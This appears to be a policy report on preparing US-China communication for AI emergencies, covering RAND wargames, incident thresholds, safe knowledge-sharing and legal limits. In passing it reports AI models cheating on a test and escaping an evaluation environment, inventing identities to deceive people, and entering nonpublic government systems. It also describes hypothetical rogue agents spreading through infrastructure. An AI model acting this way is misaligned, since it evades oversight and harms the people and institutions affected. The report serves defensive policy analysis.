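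This incident does not meet the first part of the stricter threshold, because the model copied files from a public website. Yet The Straits Times reported, under the headline *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns*, that the model "broke out" of its testing environment. If the two governments had agreed to report any "escape", they would have had to use the channel to report a model that cheated on a test. Defining reportable incidents by harm to outsiders would avoid this better than defining them by the model's behavior.

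The Moonshot incident also exposes a gap in the plans for the incident channel. Bessent has said that each side should be able to warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models, EconoTimes reported. In this case an American firm found the behavior in a Chinese model, and Beijing may well have learned of it from the news. The two governments therefore also need to treat the discovery of a problem in the other country's model as a trigger for contact, and to prepare a question to send when that happens.

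Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold AI talks, so the summer's incidents did not start the official dialogue. The incidents may have helped to produce the incident channel, which came in September.

### What American players chose in RAND's exercises

RAND has rehearsed larger emergencies in a series of exercises called Infinite Potential. By October 2025 it had run 52 of them using nine scenarios, according to Girven, who writes for the RAND center that conducts them. Each exercise lasts two hours and usually simulates the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president on national security. A facilitator acting as national security adviser presents a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. The players discuss it, learn how it has developed, and recommend what the president should do.

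The exercise most relevant to contacting China is Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times from spring 2025. In the scenario, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), the players first learned of a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks had occurred worldwide, and the government did not know who was responsible.

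The players' approach to China depended almost entirely on whom they blamed for the attack. If China had launched it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to preempt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI agent had done it, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks before the agent could spread. They thought these responses were mutually exclusive, because the United States could hardly mobilize against China while seeking its close help. They also identified steps that made sense whoever was responsible, including strengthening critical infrastructure defenses and isolating data centers the attacker might have compromised.

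In the second half, set a week later, the players got confirmation that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were now taking over factories. Players in all four runs said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital. They said diplomatic cooperation would be hard to set up from nothing in the time available, so they wanted officials to have already built a back channel to Beijing on rogue AI, which would have made both sides familiar with the threat. They also asked for ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the crisis.

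These results are useful evidence of what Americans would try in such an emergency, but they have limits. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. In one run, 11 of the 12 players were analysts, nine of them junior. Nobody played the Chinese leadership, so the exercises cannot show whether Beijing would have responded. The players' willingness to work with China depended on knowing who was responsible. The game confirmed this after one week, but real investigators might still not know after months.

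In the Two Moonshots scenario, which RAND ran six times, the trigger was a jump in AI capabilities. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players first saw intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then an American company asked for government support, claiming that it had already reached AGI. Players often proposed increasing investment, loosening energy regulation, and giving American laboratories access to sensitive government data.

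They disagreed about China, although all of them had seen the same intelligence. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to counter Chinese progress or speed up American progress. Those who emphasized safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an entente, a limited understanding between rivals. A jump in capabilities is therefore an unreliable trigger for talks, because the response would depend on which of these groups held office.

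Viral Uplift was a set of ten exercises with 119 participants. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes the scenario, in which someone accidentally releases a virus that AI helped to create. It causes a pandemic while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The players debated whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. According to a summary by ThinkTankWeekly, they judged that containing advanced AI capabilities was probably infeasible and gave priority to resilience, for example by expanding the supply of vaccines and treatments.

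Their most urgent request was for better biological surveillance and early warning. Shenk and colleagues also highlight monitoring the spread of dangerous capabilities and gathering more intelligence. The United States could start all of this alone, but warning of an outbreak that began in China would still depend partly on what Chinese doctors and officials reported.

Girven also names a Cyber Surprise scenario among those on which RAND planned to report later.

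### When advanced AI gives both countries reasons to cooperate

In the 2025 RAND paper mentioned earlier, Michael Chase and William Marcellino urged diplomats to start laying a foundation for cooperation. They think that if either country achieved AGI, the risk of conflict could rise, but both governments could also have new reasons to reduce it. According to RAND, they also want dialogue to keep competition from turning into an avoidable war. Such dialogue would be worth having even if the two governments never agreed on anything about AI safety.

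Chase and Marcellino organize their analysis around five national security problems that their RAND colleagues Jim Mitre and Joel Predd identified. AGI might produce decisive new weapons, shift the balance of power between countries, help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction, act as an agent in its own right, or make the world less stable while countries compete to build it.

Chinese and U.S. interests align best where both countries would be victims. A terrorist group with an engineered virus, or an AI agent spreading through networks, would threaten both regardless of which had the better models. Their interests conflict over decisive weapons and shifts in power, where one country's gain would be the other's loss. They align only partly on instability, because both governments want to avoid an accidental war but either might use the other's fear of war to win concessions. By this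 reasoning, loss of control, an attack by a nonstate group and a scientific finding of danger are promising triggers for talks, while a jump in capabilities and the theft of model weights are mostly poor ones.

The United States and China may not cooperate even when both would gain from it. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race as a game in which mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each country has reason to sabotage the other, whatever the other does. Decisive weapons and the possibility of a preemptive strike make this problem worse. More surprisingly, so does repeated play, which often helps rivals in such games learn to cooperate.

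Another RAND model compares the perceived benefit of reaching AGI first with dangers such as losing control of it. In the model, incentives keep favoring faster development until the two countries can coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks. Common knowledge requires each government to know of a danger and to know that the other knows too. Laboratories in both countries could help create it by publishing the same result, but a secret intelligence report could not.

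Under the invented scores used earlier for two racing countries, restraint was the better choice only if a government thought its rival was more than two-thirds likely to hold back. If a serious accident made racing look more dangerous and took one point off every score a country gets by racing, that threshold would fall to one-third.

A government that had put the chance at 50 percent would therefore switch from racing to restraint. But if the accident also made it suspicious of its rival, and its estimate fell to 30 percent, it would keep racing. So an accident can lead two governments to cooperate only if it raises their fear of AI more than their fear of each other.

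### Whether a crisis produces cooperation

The Cuban missile crisis is the usual example of a crisis that led to cooperation. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Within ten months they had set up a hotline and, with Britain, signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

The treaty resulted from earlier negotiations as well as the crisis. The three governments had been negotiating over a test ban since 1958, and in August 1962 the Americans and British proposed a draft that banned the same three kinds of test, but the Soviet Union rejected it. When negotiators met in Moscow in July 1963, they finished in less than two weeks because the crisis had made the leaders more willing to agree and the text was largely ready. They also did not have to argue about what had happened, because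 by the end of the crisis everyone knew the missiles in Cuba were Soviet. However, the Soviet Union went on to build up its nuclear forces, so the crisis also contributed to the arms race.

COVID-19 did not lead the United States and China to cooperate more, although their health officials had worked together for years. After the 2003 outbreak of SARS, another coronavirus disease, American disease specialists worked in Beijing and helped train Chinese counterparts. In 2013 Chinese scientists promptly shared genetic sequences of a new bird flu. But by the end of 2019, the United States had sharply cut its disease-control staff in Beijing. An American adviser inside China's disease control agency had left that summer without a replacement.

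Some of the contacts still worked when COVID-19 emerged, and the heads of the two countries' disease control agencies spoke by phone in early January 2020. Relations between the presidents were also fairly good. The two governments signed a trade deal on 15 January, and nine days later Trump publicly thanked Xi and praised China's transparency. But Chinese police had reprimanded a doctor for warning colleagues about the disease, and officials did not publicly confirm that it was spreading between people until 20 January. The United States offered to send experts, but China let Americans in only as members of an international mission in February. By March, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman was suggesting that the U.S. Army had brought the virus to Wuhan, and Trump was calling it the "Chinese virus".

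In January 2020, the COVID-19 outbreak gave the United States and China a reason to talk. The presidents were on speaking terms, and both countries had an obvious interest in stopping the disease. But their interests diverged on disclosing what they knew about it. The officials who knew most had reason to keep quiet, because the facts would embarrass them. Once many people were dying, each government could deflect criticism at home by blaming the other.

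A serious AI incident would probably resemble COVID-19 more than the Cuban missile crisis. It would begin in one country, perhaps inside a company that feared lawsuits or punishment, and outsiders might argue for years about the cause. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but they are evidence against the idea that fear alone is enough to open talks. In 1963 negotiators had a draft and agreed on the basic facts, and neither government had to confess to anything. Planners can prepare a draft on AI and word the first message without admitting fault, but they cannot ensure that the two sides will agree on the facts.

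### An incident that each side blames on the other

The earlier example of an AI agent breaking into hospitals in both countries would be much harder to handle if each government suspected the other. American investigators might find that the agent is built on a Chinese open-weight model, while Chinese investigators trace its commands to servers in Virginia. Officials on both sides would be tempted to treat these findings as proof that the other government was responsible.

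Finding that an attack used a Chinese AI model or Chinese servers is weak evidence that Beijing was responsible, because anyone can download the model or rent the servers. Suppose American officials initially put the chance that Beijing is responsible at 40 percent. They think the Chinese government would use a Chinese model 60 percent of the time and other attackers would do so 50 percent of the time. Finding the model should then raise their estimate only to about 44 percent. If they instead expect Beijing to avoid Chinese models, the discovery should lower their estimate.

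The plan should allow contact when both countries are suffering damage and neither has established who is responsible. It would be useless here if it required investigators to clear China first. The Robot Insurgency players' steps that apply whoever the culprit is are most useful in this situation. The first message could describe the security hole, how to close it, and how a hospital can tell that the agent is inside its systems. This could help Chinese hospitals if Beijing wasn't behind the attack, and would reveal little if it was, because Beijing would already know nearly all of it. The sender should leave out how American intelligence traced the agent and which suspects it is watching.

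A guilty government could damage a few of its own hospitals to qualify for the exchange, which is a good reason to keep the first exchange so narrow that an attacker would gain almost nothing from it. Meanwhile, each government would keep investigating the other. Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025), in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, advise policymakers to set up a framework for decisions about AI-enabled cyberattacks even though nobody knows exactly what attackers will be able to do or when. Part of that work is deciding beforehand how sure officials must be before they warn, accuse or retaliate. A warning needs much less certainty than retaliation, and officials under pressure may forget this unless someone has written it down.

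### A danger that grows with no single event

The most serious danger may never produce a single event that would prompt anyone to call Beijing. In July 2026 RAND warned that disruptive and damaging AI incidents might become persistent as companies and governments adopt more autonomous systems. People get used to such conditions. Officials compare this month's incident with last month's and see little change, even though either would have alarmed them two years earlier.

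The two governments could deal with this by choosing a quantity to measure and a level at which they would meet. For example, they could agree to convene specialists if either country recorded more than ten incidents that met the three-part threshold in a single quarter, or when an AI agent first broke into a well-defended test network without human help. They would have to fix the level in advance, against a dated baseline, so that nobody could quietly raise it as incidents became more common.

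Measurement helped countries act on damage to the ozone layer. British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments, including those of the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed on a treaty to limit the chemicals responsible. AI is harder to measure because tests become outdated. Sperisen and colleagues say that agents have outgrown earlier, simpler tests and that evaluators now need more realistic and expensive ones with human defenders. An indicator that the two governments chose in 2026 might be of little use by 2028. Companies could also hide incidents to keep the count down.

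A fixed schedule is cruder but more dependable. The two governments could agree that specialists will meet every six months to review the trend, whether or not anything has happened. This would turn part of the contingency plan into standing engagement, though either side could still cancel meetings when relations worsen. The indicator could then serve as a backup. If the count passes the agreed level after a political dispute has stopped the meetings, officials who want to resume them can point to a commitment their own government made before the dispute.

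## What the two sides could share without helping each other compete

The warning about the hospital agent would be easy to share, but it is harder to tell whether most other knowledge about AI safety is safe to share. A method that makes a model safer can also make it more capable, and a frank description of a weakness can help an attacker as much as a defender.

### Capability spillover and the other risks

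Capability spillover occurs when a rival uses knowledge shared for safety to improve its AI's performance. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) describes several ways this can happen. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give answers that earn better ratings. Developers can use this technique to teach a model American values or Communist Party ideology. They can also use a test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks to train it in that skill. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how models work internally, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. These designs are no safer, but they help developers who are short of chips, as many in China are.

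*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four risks of cooperation. Joint research might advance the world's best AI, or it might help the weaker side catch up. It might also expose other national secrets. For example, nobody can model an AI-enabled attack on a power grid in detail without describing the grid. A partner might also use the contact to do harm, perhaps by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

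They then rated four areas of research against these risks:

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
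| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are rated least risky because they put into writing what both sides already know. Verification research develops ways to check claims about AI systems, and it does little to improve models. It becomes riskier when researchers need details of each other's chips, or when a partner could build in a hidden way to fake compliance. Shared infrastructure includes computing clusters, which a partner could use for other purposes.

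Sharing evaluations is risky because the techniques testers use to draw out a model's best performance can also help developers improve their products. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step". The instruction is useful in testing, but it also improved models' results on many tasks, and some developers later built it into their products.

These ratings are the judgments of 22 authors, who call them preliminary. The rating for evaluations may already be too low, since a prompt that draws out the best cyber performance of a 2026 model is more useful to an attacker than one written for the models of early 2025. The ratings also leave out the benefits of cooperation, so a low rating means only that working together would be fairly safe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) names certain verification mechanisms,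 risk-management standards and risk evaluations as areas where rivals could both gain, but it cites Bucknall and colleagues for this, so it is not independent support.

### Whether to avoid technical subjects

RAND's 2025 commentary has a simpler rule: it is safer to avoid technical cooperation with China and concentrate on subjects such as risk-management frameworks, red lines and incident reporting. The United States might also learn from these talks. All three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting, while American policymakers were still discussing the idea.

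Even nontechnical advice can have a downside, which RAND compares to giving a driver seatbelts and brakes. If Chinese developers made their systems more reliable, China's military might use them in more dangerous settings. If a safeguard halved the chance of failure per use but the armed forces then used the system three times as often, they would have 50 percent more failures on average. This is a good reason to keep help with military systems off the agenda, but a much weaker reason to withhold help from hospitals or power companies that would use AI anyway.

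The main argument against withholding technical knowledge is that skilled Chinese researchers will soon discover most of it themselves. RAND partly accepts this but replies that even a few months' lead could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. That reply is stronger now that most estimates put Chinese models less than a year behind American ones in cyber operations, because a method that saved Chinese developers three months would close more than a quarter of that gap.

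But the reply applies only to secrets. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate on AI more than researchers from any other pair of countries, and that in 2017 China became the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety papers. American officials would gain nothing by refusing to discuss a method that Chinese researchers can already read about.

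RAND's rule would also exclude verification research because it is highly technical, even though Bucknall and colleagues rate it as one of the safest areas. A better test is what an exchange would newly enable the recipient to do. This test would allow the two sides to share a technical form for reporting incidents, but not a nontechnical account of how guards patrol a data center.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues more broadly that no state benefits if a rival loses control of superintelligent AI, so every state has reason to share methods for making such systems do what their developers intend. Its historical example is a lock for nuclear weapons. The argument is persuasive about the worst accidents, but the problem of spillover remains because an AI system that reliably follows orders is also more useful to a rival's army.

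### How the United States helped rivals secure nuclear weapons

A permissive action link, or PAL, prevents anyone without authorization from detonating a nuclear weapon. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic PAL designs with the Soviet Union. American officials had a selfish reason to share them, because a rogue Soviet officer might have fired a missile at an American city.

In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studied when states share nuclear safety and security technology with rivals. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarizes his main factors as the complexity of the technology and the trust between the two sides. Early permissive action links (PALs), the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, were simple enough that Americans could explain the idea without revealing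 sensitive facts about their weapons, and Soviet engineers could then build their own.

More complex safety technology depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and cannot fully write down. Engineers pass it on by working together, often for months, and by examining each other's equipment. Later American permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon, sat deep inside the warhead, so an engineer could hardly help a foreign colleague fit one without discussing how the warhead worked. This kind of help would have been the most valuable, but it would also have required the most trust between the two sides.

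According to RAND's commentary, earlier contact between specialists also helped the United States cooperate with the Soviet Union, and the lack of such contact impeded cooperation with China and Pakistan even though circumstances tended to favor sharing. American policymakers also worried that better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness and so increase the overall danger.

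China and the United States did cooperate on civilian nuclear matters. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, traces this work to the political opening of the early 1970s, when China was a latecomer to the field and eager to learn (*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, 2026). In the 1990s, laboratories in the two countries worked together on protecting nuclear material, but that program collapsed at the end of the decade, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

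Some contacts recovered. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes joint work between 2014 and 2020, including on protection against nuclear and radiological terrorism, that built on long relationships between scientists. In 2016 the two governments opened a nuclear security center outside Beijing. According to NTI (2026), an American nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on the subject, but experts from both countries met at the center in July 2026.

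The precedent suggests that rivals can share a simple idea in writing even when relations are bad, but need years of contact to share a complex practice. It also shows that an accusation of theft can end cooperation on a different subject. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that accusations of AI theft were also in the background of the September 2026 talks, although experts still saw room to cooperate on cybersecurity and crisis management.

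Many AI safety techniques make a model better at its job, whereas a permissive action link (PAL) did not make a nuclear bomb more powerful. The nuclear record may therefore make AI cooperation look easier than it is, at least for training methods.

### A graded list, from the easiest topics to the hardest

Officials could grade each topic by how much a rival would gain from it and whether it can be explained in writing. The topics below are ranked by those two criteria. Several are safe to share only in general terms.

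1. Definitions and incident categories are ready to share now. Agreeing on what makes an incident "serious" teaches nobody how to build a model, and it makes each country's reports intelligible to the other. Bucknall and colleagues would also have the two sides specify what information to report, to whom, and for incidents of what type and size. Very detailed categories could reveal which systems a government most fears losing, so the list should stay short.

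2. Risk-management procedures are also ready, because both countries have already published frameworks that officials could compare line by line. They should leave out staff names, sites and testing schedules. The main danger is political. Bucknall and colleagues note that states and companies often use standard-setting to promote their own interests, although they regard Chinese misuse of the process as more the exception than the rule.

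3. Red lines are safe to discuss in general terms. Scientists from both countries have already agreed in public on some, including AI systems that copy themselves autonomously or deceive regulators. Exact thresholds need more care. If American officials named the particular industrial control system that no model should be able to break into, they would be pointing to a target.

4. Evaluation methods need review by subject. Tests for reliability or false statements reveal little, and Chinese specialists could help American ones test models in Chinese. For biological and cyber risks, the two sides could compare how they design a test, such as how many attempts they allow and whom they use as a comparison group. They should keep back the questions and the prompts that draw out a model's best performance. Leaked questions could also end up in training data and inflate later scores.

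5. Evaluation results are more sensitive than methods, since detailed scores for an unreleased model show how far ahead its developer is and where the model is weak. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports former officials' view that safety talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read that too. The two governments could begin with open-weight models, which both can test for themselves. For other models, they could say whether a result crossed an agreed line and leave out the score.

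6. Safeguards against biological and cyber misuse are safe to share only if they still work when an attacker knows about them. A company that makes DNA to order can explain that it checks customers and screens for dangerous sequences. But a list of the questions that a model's filter blocks would show a terrorist both what is dangerous and what the filter misses. Details of a software flaw help attackers until users have repaired it, so they should normally go out together with the repair.

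7. Interpretability methods that researchers have not yet published should stay private in most cases. Bucknall and colleagues do not rate this field, and the evidence of spillover is RAND's few cases of more efficient designs. The gain to a rival could be large, however, and would be hard to predict. If researchers used such a method to discover a serious danger in a training technique common to both countries, they could share the danger and a way to reproduce it without handing over the whole method.

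8. Specific security practices for model weights belong at the bottom, because a full account of how a company guards its weights would help a thief plan a theft. General standards are much safer. A rule that two people must approve any copying of the weights gives little away. Bucknall and colleagues suggest joint standards, and ways for an outsider to confirm that a laboratory has suitable protection without seeing the weights. They compare this to encryption, where countries have agreed on international standards while keeping their own systems private.

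A severe emergency could justify moving an item up the list. For example, if a criminal group had stolen a model and was attacking both countries, American officials might release details of a safeguard that they would normally withhold. They would decide better and faster if specialists had already written down what the United States would lose from each release.

### What American and Chinese documents have in common

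Discussing a safe topic can still be unproductive if the two sides understand it differently. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) examines 44 documents for common ground, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, technical standards, company white papers and reports on new models. The researchers read the documents in their original languages and labeled 430 passages by the risk or form of governance they concerned. Two authors separately judged how far the countries agreed on each subject, then resolved their differences through discussion.

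They found strong overlap on the risks of unreliable systems and of users knowing too little about the AI they deal with. The documents also largely agreed on using AI to improve safety and on consulting companies, experts and other interested groups. Overlap was moderate on dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity, bias, robustness and interpretability, and on several forms of oversight, including model evaluations, adversarial testing and outside audits. It was weak on privacy, risk assessments, information disclosure and legal liability.

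The areas of strong overlap are mostly uncontroversial, and the areas of moderate overlap matter more for an emergency. For example, documents from both countries mentioned the danger that AI might help someone make chemical or biological weapons. But a test by a Chinese state-linked institute put hazardous chemicals in the same category of forbidden content as gambling and pornography, while the American documents focused more on how much a model would help an attacker beyond what was already on the internet. A Chinese and an American official could therefore both report that a model had "passed" a chemical safety test and mean different things.

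Testing practices may be converging. In its review of earlier research, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that Chinese laboratories acknowledged dangerous-capability testing but had not yet adopted it systematically. It also cites the AI Frontiers project, which observed that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk evaluations were closer to American and British ones.

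Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the governments discuss testing for capabilities that matter to national security and keeping advanced AI from nonstate groups. They would leave reliability and robustness to technical standards bodies, which would deal only with commercial products. The two sides overlap little on risk assessments, which is a reason to exchange procedures early. Those procedures are safe to share, and neither side can assume that it understands the other's.

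The comparison is a better guide to vocabulary than to current policy. The researchers collected the documents in April 2024. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from an order by President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The researchers also did not formally measure how consistently different people labeled the passages.

### Legal limits and permissions to draft ahead

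The main American restrictions are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces. They cover technology and software as well as goods. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that when an American releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country. Sharing controlled technology with a Chinese delegate at a meeting in Washington could therefore count as an export to China.

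The regulations leave several ways to share safety research. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* exempts most unclassified technology and software that is already published. BIS treats a manuscript or algorithm as published if its author sends it to foreign co-authors or researchers, intending to make it public on acceptance. Some encryption software remains controlled even after publication, which could matter in talks about securing model weights. A related rule, BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, exempts research results that the researchers intend to publish.

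Work on technical standards has its own exemption from U.S. export controls. In July 2024, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Major Update to U.S. Leadership* (2024) announced a rule to help Americans take part in international standard-setting. The law firm Seyfarth notes that technology released during this work falls outside the regulations if the release meets the rule's conditions. This can include releases to organizations on the Entity List, which American exporters generally need a license to supply. The exemption could be useful for AI because BIS added the Chinese AI company Z.ai, then called Zhipu, to the list in January 2025. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Issues New Rule to Remove Export Control Barriers for Standards-Setting Activities* (2024) quotes BIS's reasoning that losing American leadership in standards would be a greater threat than releasing "low-level technology".

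These exemptions do not cover classified information. Officials would need separate approval to disclose it, and the Atomic Energy Act adds strict limits on information about nuclear weapons design. An evaluation of whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon might be subject to both restrictions.

Commerce can also impose new limits without warning. On 12 June 2026 it sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a company now needs a license for something it could previously export freely. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the requirement applied to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and to any foreign person worldwide, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone.

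An American laboratory cannot be sure that letting Chinese specialists test a model online would be legal, or that it would stay legal. Harvard Law Review doubted that a person who only sends prompts to a model receives its technology, though it thought handing over model weights probably would be an export. In May 2025 BIS rescinded a rule that would have created a specific control category for weights. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the directive's breadth unprecedented.

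Commerce relaxed the order within weeks. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes a letter that allowed access for "certain trusted partners". The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Commerce lifted the controls entirely after Anthropic added safeguards.

China also restricts what its organizations can share. Its law on state secrets, revised in 2024, covers some scientific and technical information, and Chinese organizations need approval before giving state secrets to foreigners. The revised law also protects "work secrets", which are less sensitive but could still do harm if they leaked. The 2021 Data Security Law and its supporting rules require companies to pass a government security assessment before sending "important data" abroad. A Chinese laboratory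 might reasonably worry that detailed evaluation results fall into one of these categories. Its staff have a further reason to say little because the counter-espionage law, as revised in 2023, covers documents and data that bear on national security even if they are not state secrets.

Another Chinese rule could block the most useful part of an emergency message. Since September 2021, China has prohibited people from giving details of undisclosed software flaws to foreign organizations other than the product's maker. If Chinese investigators found the flaw in an American program that the agent was using to enter hospitals, they could tell the American company but probably not the U.S. government.

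Each government could draft permissions for such cases in advance. Commerce could prepare a license, perhaps modeled on the "trusted partners" letter, that would let named American laboratories send listed kinds of safety information to named Chinese recipients for 30 days. The license would take effect only when the owner of the contingency plan activated it. The pre-cleared technical notice could be a standard form with blanks for the affected product, the signs of an intrusion and the repair.

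The simplest way to permit discussion of material is to publish it, so American officials should publish definitions, procedures and general testing methods before a crisis. Publication won't work for an unrepaired flaw, because attackers would learn of it at the same time as potential victims such as hospitals. The need to share information about such flaws is the best reason to prepare a license in advance.

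Beijing would also need to act, because an American license cannot protect a Chinese engineer from prosecution. Its regulators could decide in advance that agreed incident categories and test summaries are neither secrets nor important data. They could also exempt notices sent through the incident channel from the rule on software flaws.

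## Communication in the first hours of an AI incident

An official with a cleared technical notice still needs someone in the other capital who will receive it, recognize it as genuine and act on it. Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to create a channel for such messages, but they have said very little about how it would work.

### What an incident channel needs

A working channel needs named staff on duty around the clock. Beijing is 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington, so a message sent from Washington in mid-afternoon arrives before dawn. Each shift also needs someone who can tell a failing AI model from an ordinary software fault. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy advise against relying on existing hotlines, partly because they lack such expertise. They suggest pairing diplomats with specialists.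 The State Department would work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the U.S. government's main contact with AI developers, and China's Foreign Ministry with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's lead AI regulator.

The staff need an agreed threshold for sending an alert. Karson and Koh define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behavior endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. This definition would probably exclude the July break-in at Hugging Face. Karson and Koh also propose three tiers of use and regular non-emergency exchanges, so staff could practice on smaller cases without treating each one as a crisis.

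A threshold should not depend on anyone's intent, because officials can see that a hospital has lost its records long before they know why. In 2015 the two governments promised not to steal trade secrets through hacking "with the intent of" helping their own companies. Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, calls that pledge short-lived and unenforceable because neither side trusted the other to judge intent.

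Each message should follow a fixed form that gives the affected product, the signs of an intrusion, the repair, the time, and the sender's confidence in each statement. Karson and Koh would draw on existing work, including the reporting framework of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Each message also needs a serial number so the recipient knows which one is the latest.

Authentication has become harder because AI can imitate a voice or write a convincing official letter. In the British security test disclosed in August, a model invented identities to deceive real people. An AI agent attacking hospitals might deceive a duty officer in the same way. The two governments therefore need an encrypted line and a second route, such as an embassy, to confirm a code.

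Each side could write in its own language and attach terms from an agreed glossary to help with translation. Software can translate a page in seconds, but a person should still check words such as *anquan* and "superintelligence".

A deadline for acknowledgement matters because an AI agent can spread quickly. If the number of hospitals it had entered doubled every four hours, that number would grow by about 40 percent during a two-hour wait. Over 48 hours it would grow by a factor of 4,096, so in practice the agent would have reached every hospital it could. The deadline should apply only to confirming that a qualified person has read the message. A full reply may take much longer.

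Both sides also need rules on how they may use the information in an incident notice. A recipient might agree to use a notice only to protect networks, and not to publish it or cite it in a sanctions case. Neither government could enforce such a rule, so a sender should include only information whose misuse it could tolerate.

### What the governments have said about the channel

The United States proposed the channel at the talks in New York on 20 September. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the two sides kept chip controls out of the proposal and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted. As proposed, the system would cover incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The presidents endorsed a channel within the week.

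Bessent gave the fullest American account in a speech on 10 November, but news reports differ on how firm the commitment was. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which summarizes the text released by the Treasury, reports that the two sides expected to establish the channel. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that they had already agreed to establish it. Neither describes a channel in operation. Shi and Liu's Xinhua report on the speech, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (2026), mentions the dialogue but not the channel.

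The table compares the requirements with the public record as of early December 2026.

| Requirement | What the governments have said publicly | Still unspecified |
|---|---|---|
| Staff on duty | Nothing | Host agencies, names, hours |
| Threshold | "Serious incidents" involving a country's own models, in Bessent's account | What counts as serious; incidents of unknown origin |
| Message format | Nothing | All of it |
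| Authentication | Nothing | All of it |
| Translation | Each government uses its own name for the technology | Glossary, working languages |
| Acknowledgement | Alerts should be prompt | Any deadline, for sending or for replying |
| Use of information | Nothing | All of it |

The U.S. and Chinese governments may have privately settled some of the basic procedures. If they have not, officials would have to negotiate them during the first emergency. EconoTimes summarizes Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria and a common idea of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

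A recent case shows how unclear the threshold is. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered nonpublic parts of an Australian government service that publishes health insurance statistics, EconoTimes reported. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The incident involved an American model and an Australian government system, but not China, and nobody has explained whether Washington should report such a case to Beijing. The hypothetical agent in the hospitals would be even harder to classify, because for days it might not count as either country's "own model".

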